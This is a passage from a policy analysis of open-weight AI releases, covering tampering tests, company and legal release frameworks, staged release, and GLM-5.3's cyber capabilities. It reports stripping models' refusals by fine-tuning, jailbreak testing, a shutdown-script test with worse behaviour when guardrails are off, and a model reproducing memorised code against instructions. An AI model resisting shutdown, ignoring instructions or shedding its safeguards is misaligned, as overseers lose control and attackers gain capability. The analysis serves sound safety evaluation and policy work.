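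The 40% figure is for an unaltered model. Someone with the weights could train it further and raise or lower the rate, deliberately or by accident. Ideally, a developer deciding whether to publish would measure each behaviour in the model as hosted, as downloaded and as altered. Concordia AI's result covers the first two conditions. OpenAI's Gryphon result covers the last two, with gpt-oss scoring zero as released and above the experts' 20% after harmful training.

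The difference between the figures for the hosted and downloaded models shows how much protection the developer gives up by publishing the weights. The difference between the figures for the downloaded and altered models shows how far the developer can rely on the safeguards inside the weights. If even the altered model is harmless, neither difference matters much.

### How many developers report tampering tests

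Casper's team looked at what developers said publicly about safety measures for open models. It took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose language model in 2025, chose each one's most popular model family as of October, and read the technical reports. Casper and colleagues found the following:

| Safety measure | Reports that mention it, out of ten |
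|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 |
| Tests of the model after tampering | 1 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and altered versions | 0 |

Of the ten reports, only OpenAI's on gpt-oss included tampering tests. The other nine covered models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Nvidia, IBM, Microsoft, LG, Z.AI and the group behind LLaDA. The team also checked reports on image and video models that people often use to make deepfakes, and none mentioned tampering tests.

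A developer may run tests without describing them, and Casper and colleagues warn against reading the table as a scorecard. The models were also selected by popularity, so the table includes small ones that would pose little danger whoever used them. Skipping an expensive test is defensible for those models but harder to defend for a developer's strongest models, where nobody outside the company can tell whether an unreported test was run.

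Casper and colleagues also wrote that, as far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests from before its release. Inkling is now another, though the company behind it has published much less detail. Practice may also be changing at Z.AI. Its report on GLM-4.5 was one of the nine without tampering tests, but the company has since co-written the guidance with Concordia AI that calls such tests necessary.

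Some of the evidence on Kimi K3 came from the British and American institutes' cyber tests described earlier. The model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting the attacks, so removing refusals might have made little difference, as with gpt-oss. But further training could still have raised its scores. A new survey would have to cover Kimi K3 and later models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo.

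Closed models have the same problem in a milder form, because the host can still respond if its tests missed something. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate their models because they don't test versions trained for a particular dangerous task. According to the article, only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and there was little evidence of how well it had kept the commitment.

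Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests of tampering, developers will have a reason to add superficial safeguards that score well but are easy to remove. A company that spends months on a filter for its training data may score no better on StrongREJECT than one that adds brief refusal training at the end. If the filter worked, the first company would score better than the second on tests of altered models.

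Such tests would be more convincing if developers said beforehand what result would stop a release. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both released their models' weights after their studies, perhaps because the models were safe enough. But OpenAI has kept its thresholds private and the Inkling card gives none, so outsiders can't tell how close either company came to withholding the weights.

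## What release policies and laws ask for

OpenAI chose to fine-tune gpt-oss for harmful tasks before releasing it, while most developers of popular open models have reported no such test. A policy or law could require one before release. To judge how close a document comes to this, we can ask whether the developer must test the model without system-level safeguards, whether it must test the model after tampering, what result blocks the release, and who decides.

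DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026, and Concordia AI and Z.AI published their joint guidance in November. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind occasionally revise their frameworks for dangerous capabilities, so the table gives the date of each edition. Developers can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the United States, the main documents are California's SB 53 (a 2025 law on the most advanced models) and the accord that the White House signed with AI companies in September 2026.

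| Document | Test without system-level safeguards? | Test after tampering? | What blocks release? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek policy (December 2026) | Yes | Not mentioned in press accounts | Unacceptable remaining risk; for the strongest models, no safety margin on record | The company, with its ethics committee for stronger models |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework (November 2026) | Yes | Yes | Crossing a red line | The developer |
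| OpenAI framework (April 2025) | Yes | In part, on a version that almost never refuses | "High" capability without sufficient safeguards | Company leaders, on internal advice |
| Meta framework (February 2025) | Depends on the planned release | Not specified | "High" or "Critical" risk | Company leaders |
| Google DeepMind framework (September 2025) | Not specified for open weights | Not specified for open weights | A critical capability without an adequate safety case | Internal governance bodies |
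| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Depends on the planned release | In effect, since safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning | Risk the developer can't show to be acceptable | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | No | No | Only the developer's own published rules | The developer |
| White House accord (September 2026) | None reported | None reported | Nothing reported | The company |

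Only the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework explicitly calls for tampering tests before every release of a leading model's weights, and no developer is required to follow it.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, the company compares a new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, then places it in one of three tiers. The model's overall ranking doesn't affect its tiers, according to the Beijing News (新京报). A model with mediocre average scores could therefore face the strictest conditions because of its skill at hacking.

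| Tier | Ability in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a safety margin |

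A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek would treat as unacceptable. According to the news site Guancha (观察者网), the company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets five across the four areas. DeepSeek may release an L3 model only if the remaining risk is far enough below the red line, and it must record that margin internally.

For an L2 model, the company must put safeguards in place, prioritizing those that still work after release. It must also test the model without guardrails, consider releasing it in phases, and get the committee's explicit approval. These conditions come from the fullest press account of the 12-page document, by Cheng Qian (程茜) of the technology site Zhidongxi.

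Press accounts disagree on two details. Cheng lists the guardrail-free test among the L2 conditions, but Liu and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) report that every model meant for download must undergo it. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* describes separate approvals for the hosted service and the weights, while the other accounts describe separate assessments. Both disagreements matter mostly for L1 models, because stronger models need the committee's approval before DeepSeek can publish their weights either way.

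The tiers work well for a model like Kimi K3, which in July 2026 led the open models on cyber tests but was well behind the closed ones. DeepSeek's policy would have put it in L2 and required extra scrutiny.

But the tiers also move whenever another company publishes a stronger model. Suppose DeepSeek had a model that scored 40% on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test on which Kimi K3 scored 32% in July and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in August. If that test alone set the tier, the model would have needed committee approval in early August but only an ordinary assessment by September, although it hadn't changed. That makes sense if only marginal risk matters. But L1 doesn't call for a red-line analysis, so if a competitor published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could follow with a slightly weaker one that crossed it too.

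DeepSeek requires its staff to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, how uncertain they are, and how much the release adds to the risk, both by itself and cumulatively. The cumulative estimate is meant to catch risk that builds up through many small increases, but Cheng's account gives no figure at which DeepSeek would stop a release.

According to Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技), when DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. Removing the capability is the most interesting choice for open weights, because people who download the model can't restore it just by disabling refusals. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced steps to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models before publishing weights. It is an open question whether such reductions survive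 fine-tuning.

### Who sits on the ethics committee

DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts as needed. DeepSeek also keeps the people who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases.

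That separation is useful because a team that has promised a launch date has a reason to interpret a borderline result favorably. But everyone with a guaranteed seat on the committee works for DeepSeek, and some work on the products whose release the committee could delay. Liu doubts that companies will follow such rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

Outsiders will find it hard to check the safety margin for DeepSeek's L3 models, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis. It does promise to use each model card to confirm that the assessment took place, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give reasons for the release. Readers would learn that DeepSeek thinks there is a margin, but not necessarily how wide it is. OpenAI created much the same problem when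 it kept its biology thresholds private.

Nor is it certain that the policy, which disappeared from DeepSeek's website, is in force.

### What a test without guardrails leaves switched on

For white-box researchers, the most important question about DeepSeek's policy is what "guardrail-free" means. If it means only that DeepSeek turns off the filters on its servers, the test measures what an ordinary downloader would get. If it also means fine-tuning or editing the model, the test comes closer to measuring what a skilled attacker would get.

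The press accounts suggest the narrower meaning, in which a model keeps its refusals during a guardrail-free test. The Beijing News explains such a test as a second round of evaluation with the service-layer protections switched off, so that the model is closer to the one outsiders will have. Cheng describes the model's built-in safety, which comes from filtering its training text and from later safety training, as a separate layer from the external guardrails. None of the accounts mentions testing after fine-tuning or direct editing, so they don't show that DeepSeek has committed to it.

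This could put a model in the wrong tier. For example, the hypothetical model from the discussion of baselines completes 6 of 100 dangerous tasks as released and 60 once someone removes its safeguards. The best existing open model completes 20 as released and 50 without its safeguards.

- With refusals intact, the new model scores 6 against 20, which makes it L1.
- With refusals removed from both, it scores 60 against 50, which makes it at least L2.

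The new model would not reach the red-line analysis or the committee because it had been trained to refuse, even though anyone could remove the refusals after downloading it. DeepSeek's testers might avoid this problem by using tasks that don't trigger refusals, as many cyber tests do. For biology, where models refuse more often, they would probably need an altered version of the model.

DeepSeek tests what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and then whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk enough. Liu's account gives the example of deception, distinguishing a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is sensible for a hosted service, and it also matters for honest downloaders, who don't want a model that resists being shut down. But someone who wants to misuse the weights can train the inclination into the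 model, so its absence shouldn't lower the estimated risk of misuse much.

The L2 rule favours safeguards that still work after release. This gives DeepSeek a reason to go further and have someone attack its safeguards with access to the weights, because it can't otherwise know which ones will still work.

### The zones in the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues are much clearer about tampering. They want developers to consider every version others could make from the weights, and to test safeguards against fine-tuning, direct editing, changes to internal activity, pruning, compression, merging with other models, and inserted backdoors. Outside auditors would need full access to the weights.

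Developers should begin this work before training. Tse and colleagues ask them to estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger. A developer planning a bigger model should therefore expect removing its safeguards to increase its dangerous ability more, and may want to filter the training text, which it can't do after training.

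The framework then sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** The developer may publish the weights if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the original and for versions that others might make, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and the sites that host the weights. The developer can release the model in stages, limit it to vetted researchers or approved users, or offer it through an API while it evaluates a wider release.
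- **Red:** The model crosses a red line, and the developer suspends or postpones the release until it has evaluated the model again.

A model that is safe only because it refuses can't qualify as green. An attack that draws more dangerous ability out of a model rated green could move it to yellow or red. If that happens after release, the developer can do little, and Tse and colleagues expect hosting sites and other organisations to respond.

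The framework sets a lower danger threshold for open weights than for closed models. The threshold depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Publishing the weights increases the risk from the first two factors, because anyone can run the model anywhere and the developer can't shut out the most capable attackers.

The reasoning is sound, but the framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be. If a closed model counts as dangerous at 70 points on some test, an open one might count as dangerous at 65 or at 40, and the difference could decide most releases. Tse and colleagues want developers to make an overall judgement instead of applying a test for each factor. They accept that developers will weigh the same model differently, so a developer that wants to release a model can probably interpret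 the framework in a way that allows it.

Including society's resilience creates a problem too. A model that is good at hacking might be acceptable once organisations have repaired the flaws it can find. But the weights reach every country on the same day, and some hospitals and governments will be far behind others in making those repairs. The framework also leaves the developer to decide whose resilience counts.

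Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open weights make worse, because they found no substantial evidence that open weights increase it. That omission is now hard to defend. In the same month, Concordia AI ran a shutdown-script test on a DeepSeek model and found worse behaviour without the host's guardrails. According to Cheng, DeepSeek commissioned that evaluation. DeepSeek's own policy includes loss of control in the tests for every release. One result on one model doesn't settle the question, but it is the kind of evidence that Tse and colleagues said would make them reconsider.

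The framework is voluntary, and China's official guidance is less demanding. According to Tse and colleagues, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls on model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. These measures may help honest users, but they don't include criteria for when a developer should keep its weights private.

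### OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was in force when the company released gpt-oss. The framework has testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't lower its capability scores. A model that reaches "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before anyone outside the company can use it. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

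The same rule is much stricter for released weights than for a hosted service, because only safeguards inside the model can meet it once the weights are public, and none has yet proved reliable against tampering. For now, reaching High should nearly rule out an open release.

However, OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High-capability system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This makes the argument that others will publish anyway into a company rule, with better conditions than people usually attach to it.

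Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, set out three risk levels in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Meta stops developing a model at "Critical" risk, meaning it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. It doesn't release a model at "High" risk, which would significantly help someone towards such a scenario, and it may release one at "Moderate" risk. Meta takes the planned form of release into account and tests the model with tools that an attacker might add. The framework doesn't list malicious fine-tuning as a required test.

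Meta's highest level applies only to a model that would "uniquely" enable a scenario, so a new model doesn't reach it if another model already makes the same scenario possible, however dangerous the new one is. Meta has since written an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Tse and colleagues cite as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open models after release are still underdeveloped.

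The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is organised around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Before releasing a model that has reached one, the company has to make a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The framework treats weights mainly as something to protect from theft, and calls for tighter security as models become more dangerous.

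The framework offers much less guidance on publishing weights. Stolen weights may reach only one group unless the thief posts them, while a public release makes them available to everyone from the start. A capability that justifies strong security against theft should therefore count heavily against publication. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, but these have been weaker than its best closed models, so the gap in the framework may not have mattered much yet.

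### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of its other duties, but not if their models have systemic risk. Tse and colleagues list the code's measures for providers who release such models openly as model evaluations, adversarial testing, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity.

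The part of the code most relevant to white-box research requires safeguards to be robust enough under attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks. Developers must also take into account how they will release and distribute the model. A company that publishes weights would have to show either that the safeguards survive tampering or that the model is acceptable without them. It can't sensibly meet this standard by showing that its hosted filter works.

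The developer still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies them to its model. Unlike under a company framework, though, the European Commission's AI Office can ask for the evidence, and from August 2026 the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. For an open model, that order would come too late unless the Commission acted before publication.

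Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign.

The threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is also a poor guide to which open models are dangerous. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of chip time. At a plausible 400 trillion calculations a second for each chip, that comes to

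2.1 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

or less than a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but the presumption alone would have missed the open model whose worst-case misuse its developer has studied in the most public detail.

People who strip a model of its refusals mostly fall outside these rules as well. Under EU rules, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a rough test of whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained for 2.1 million chip-hours, the threshold is 700,000. Anthropic needed about 2,200 to remove the refusals of GLM-5.3, which is probably a much larger model than gpt-oss. The test seems designed to spare small companies that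 adapt models for ordinary purposes, and it does, but it also usually leaves the original developer as the only one with a duty to consider what a stripped version could do.

### American policy since the NTIA report

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to study open model weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the US government's most thorough examination of them, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The NTIA assessed marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed indicators, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

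The executive order defined a dual-use model by its dangerous abilities, even if the developer had added safeguards to stop people from using them. Worst-case testing likewise assumes that safeguards may fail. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but didn't make release depend on those results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

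The Commerce Department also tried to control exports of weights with a January 2025 rule that covered the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. In May, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and left developers to decide whether to release them.

So far, the US government has acted more forcefully against closed models than open ones. The export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone within days of a reported jailbreak. A similar order against an open model would have to come before its release, and the NTIA's advice to watch for warning signs helps little if nobody checks for them until the weights are public.

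The White House accord doesn't appear to fill this gap. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that six companies, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. The accord doesn't make any of these steps a condition for publishing weights. An auditor could ask whether a company had tested a stripped version of its model, and the standards could require that test, but both depend on documents that don't exist yet. The accord is also voluntary, and the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that haven't signed it.

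California came closer to a rule about tampering in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on the largest models. It would have required developers to explain how their tests dealt with the possibility that someone would modify a model to cause critical harm. Many supporters of open weights opposed the bill because they feared it would make developers liable for what strangers did with their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

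SB 53, which he signed a year later, is mainly about transparency. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU figure. Large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law's definition of releasing a model includes letting others modify or copy it, so the law covers open weights. It doesn't prescribe a test or set a result that would stop a release.

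Even so, a company that publishes a rule against releasing certain weights and then breaks it could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The penalty makes the wording of company frameworks more important, but it may encourage companies to keep that wording vague. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Z.ai therefore did not count as a large developer, even though it published what was probably the most capable open-weight model of June 2026.

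### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, 22 days later. The assessment was too late to affect the release, but it could help companies decide whether to use the model and inform governments about the next model.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 much as someone who downloaded it would run it, using the weights from Hugging Face on its own servers with no added filters. It gave the model 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, first unmodified and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

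GLM-5.2 behaved differently on ten longer tasks that required building a working attack on a browser component step by step. It never refused these tasks, which didn't openly state a malicious purpose. On sensitive biology questions, it answered more often than the American models in the comparison but less often than other Chinese ones.

CAISI warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. It called its findings "a lower bound" because it had measured misuse only through prompts. It didn't test any version whose refusals had been removed, even when measuring what the model could do.

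CAISI made only partial use of white-box research. It accepted the main finding, that people can remove the safeguards from open models, and put it in the summary where officials would see it. But it didn't produce a figure for a version of the model without safeguards, although it had the weights and the computers to run them. Cost was probably not the obstacle, since Anthropic later removed the safeguards from the model's successor, GLM-5.3, for roughly $4,400.

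The missing test may not have mattered much for cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 hadn't refused any of the attack-building tasks, so it had few refusals to remove, although further training might have improved its skills. Testing a stripped version could have changed the assessment more for biology. CAISI's biology test scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. CAISI's general science tests checked correctness but didn't cover dangerous biology. An official who read the assessment would know that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive questions than American models do, but not how useful those answers are or how many more useful answers a stripped copy would give.

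CAISI could still find out what GLM-5.2 added beyond the best earlier open model, since GLM-5.2's weights remain public. It would need to remove both models' refusals, have experts grade their answers for accuracy, and compare the results.

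## Releasing a model in stages

CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 three weeks after Z.ai published the model's weights. In a staged release, the developer has such tests done first, widening access step by step and publishing the weights last or not at all. How much the developer can learn at each step depends on what the people with access can do to the model.

### Five steps to a public download

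| Step | Who has access | Attacks the developer can study | Attacks that appear only after the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | A few chosen outsiders | Prompting, and every white-box attack if the testers get the weights | Prompts from strangers, including people who hide what they are doing |
| Monitored API | Any customer | Prompting on a large scale, and attempts to evade filters and bans | Training the refusals away with harmful or disguised examples |
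| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who supply training examples | Malicious fine-tuning that gets past the host's checks | Direct editing, input search using the weights, and training methods the host doesn't offer |
| Controlled download | Approved organisations, under contract | Every white-box attack, by people using their own tools | Misuse by people no developer would approve, and stripped copies for everyone else |
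| Public weights | Anyone | Whatever outsiders choose to report | No further step, but new methods keep arriving |

Each step exposes the model to more people or more kinds of attack, but the developer doesn't necessarily learn more at each one. One tester given the weights in the first week can try editing them directly, which a million API customers can't do. A developer that goes straight from an API to a public download skips the third and fourth rows, and a year with few reported problems on the API would give it little evidence about them. It can fill most of that gap early by letting vetted testers alter the model on the developer's own computers.

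The API stage is still useful because users think of prompts that testers miss, and the developer learns how long it takes to notice those prompts.

A controlled download is the riskiest step before publication, because the recipients can copy the files. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. A developer should probably take this step only if it could accept the model's weights becoming public.

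### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive text. It published a much smaller version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

Each stage released a different size of the model as a permanent public download. OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions, and one group fine-tuned them on extremist writing to see how well they could produce propaganda. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

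It is hard to tell how much OpenAI achieved by withholding the full GPT-2 for nine months. In August 2019, before that period ended, two computer science graduates trained and published a model of about the same size, using roughly $50,000 of computing, so people could get a similar model elsewhere.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a further-trained version of GLM-5.2, on 14 August 2026 and held back its weights. The company writes in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". This can only have been a partial surprise, because Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

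*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* offers the explanation that Z.ai wanted a model better at finding flaws and got one that was also much better at exploiting them. Z.ai's own scores fit this. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, the new model scored 84.5% and the old one 77.2%. On ExploitGym, which has 869 tasks that require a working attack, the number completed within two hours rose from 29 to 105.

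Z.ai wrote in its launch post that it was "taking a staged approach to release", as quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Selected security partners would evaluate the model first, in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

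Accounts differ on who could use the model during the delay. Some describe a release limited to trusted partners, while SemiAnalysis reports that customers could use it through Z.ai's API and coding products. Both could be right if access was tiered, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes, with only vetted partners able to use the sensitive exploit features. By eWeek's account, Z.ai ran the first two steps at the same time and then went straight to the last.

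GLM-5.3's weights became public on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026). Noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* gives 25 August, which may be the day Z.ai created the page that would hold them. eWeek describes the model as having a base of 700 billion parameters, but Z.ai's model card lists 753 billion.

Compressed copies of GLM-5.3 lowered the hardware barrier to running it on the day it was released. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, puts the uncompressed files at 1,508 gigabytes, which would seem to be too large for most people to run. The smallest compressed copy was 217 gigabytes, and Cornelißen thinks a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a medium-sized one. However, compression reduces quality somewhat, and the model would probably run slowly.

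### What the download left behind

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) describes three protections that Z.ai said it had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training came with the download, while the screening, the monitoring and a limit on exploit features stayed on Z.ai's servers. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the weights.

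Two weeks spent improving the filters would therefore have done nothing for the download, while better refusals would have helped mainly against casual misusers.

By Cornelißen's reading, the licence is close to MIT but also requires some companies to pass a safety review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. The requirement applies to any company that sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, has had revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. Hugging Face lists the GLM-5.3 licence as "other", whereas Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the permissive MIT licence.

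The clause could help if Z.ai uses it to make large cloud companies rebuild the filters missing from the download. But those companies are the most likely to have filters and abuse teams already. A small host selling access to a stripped copy and a criminal with a rented server both fall below the threshold. Hugging Face also lists the files as downloadable without applying for approval. The clause gives Z.ai some control over its largest potential competitors in hosting, which may have been part of its purpose.

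### What outsiders found afterwards

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues report.

The security research firm Irregular reported its own tests in late October, two months after the release. It used the weights as Z.ai published them and asked GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. In those three, it got into one application, used it to reach internal services, and coordinated its work across several machines. Irregular had not recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model, although AsiaOne's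 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

"At least once" is a generous standard because it counts a scenario that the model completed in one attempt and failed in all the others, but it is fairly realistic for someone who can keep trying in private. The absence of refusals is more significant. Z.ai had spent two extra weeks on safety, yet the refusal behavior that remained in the downloadable model stopped none of these tasks. The tasks may not have looked openly malicious, as with CAISI's longer tasks for GLM-5.2, but a careful attacker would also avoid making them look malicious.

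Irregular also found evidence that memory can inflate a model's score. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, remembering the original code had helped the model. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it. CyberGym draws on known flaws, so memory may have raised GLM-5.3's score on that test too. A developer that relied on such a score could overestimate how well the model finds new flaws. Memory is less likely to explain the model's results in the three simulated attacks, where the model had to recover from failed approaches and repair its own scripts.

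Neither CAISI nor Irregular needed public weights to run tests like these. Z.ai could have given them early access and read their results before 28 August, though it would have had to wait longer, since CAISI took about three weeks after release to test each of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Testers could also have tried the model without its refusals, because Anthropic later removed them using 2,200 chip-hours, or about a day and a half on 64 chips.

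### A result that would stop the release

Testing helps a developer decide only if some result would change the decision. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing the model would bring $50 million in benefits if it is safe and cause $400 million in damage if it is dangerous. A test would catch 70% of dangerous models and wrongly fail 10% of safe ones.

- Publish at once: 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 400 = $5 million
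- Test, and withhold the model if it fails: 0.9 × 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 400 = $28.5 million
- Test, and publish whatever the result: $5 million, minus the cost of the delay

The test is equally accurate in the second and third cases, but it has value only if the developer will act on a bad result. In that case it is worth $23.5 million, before subtracting the cost of the delay. Acting on a bad result could also mean retraining the model, removing a capability or keeping the model behind an API for longer.

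From outside, GLM-5.3 looks more like the third case. At launch, before the partners had finished evaluating the model, Z.ai announced that the weights would be "publicly available soon in two weeks", as SemiAnalysis quotes it, and it released them on that schedule. Neither the model card nor the press accounts of the launch give a result that would have kept the weights private. Z.ai may have had a private rule, and it might have postponed the release again if the partners had found something alarming. Cornelißen fairly concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved, which is a good reason to publish such a rule.

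The finding that prompted the delay, GLM-5.3's 22-point lead over Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, was already known on 14 August, and two weeks of evaluation couldn't shrink that lead. If the lead was acceptable, Z.ai could have said why at the launch. Otherwise, stronger refusals were a weak remedy.

A usable stopping rule would name the test, the condition of the model, the score and what happens next. A developer could say, "If a version without refusals completes more than two of these 13 attacks, we will keep the weights private for six months and then test again." GLM-5.3 completed three with its refusals in place, so it would have failed. The limit of two is invented and someone would have to justify it, but even a debatable limit, published in advance, would let outsiders check whether the developer kept its word. A rule against releasing any model that beats the best open one would be too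 strict for most purposes, since it would stop open models from improving. DeepSeek's condition that staff consider a phased rollout for some models will lack a stopping rule until the company says what would end a phase.

### Time to repair software

A delay can also be useful even if the developer learns nothing from it, because defenders can use the time to fix their systems. This was the main purpose of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

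The defenders' head start lasted between four and five months, if it ended when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Fasano and colleagues report that they found more than 10,000 flaws. This is the best evidence that restricted access can achieve something, but the count is Anthropic's own and doesn't show how many users had received a fix by August. It is also unclear how many of the flaws defenders would have found with other tools.

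Glasswing didn't need a rule for publishing weights because Anthropic wasn't deciding whether to publish Mythos Preview's. Glasswing's weakness as a stage was that another company determined when it ended. Irregular had seen the abilities it measured in GLM-5.3 about eight months earlier in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. UK AISI therefore urges defenders to use the best closed models now, before similar skills become available without the same safeguards.

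Z.ai's two weeks were much too short for repairs. Noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* reports that, according to Z.ai's public register on 18 August, the finders had disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 flaws they had found, about 2%. The rest were under embargo, meaning the details stay secret while the software's makers prepare a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, normally allows 90 days for this. On 28 August, anyone could download a model capable of finding some of the same flaws again.

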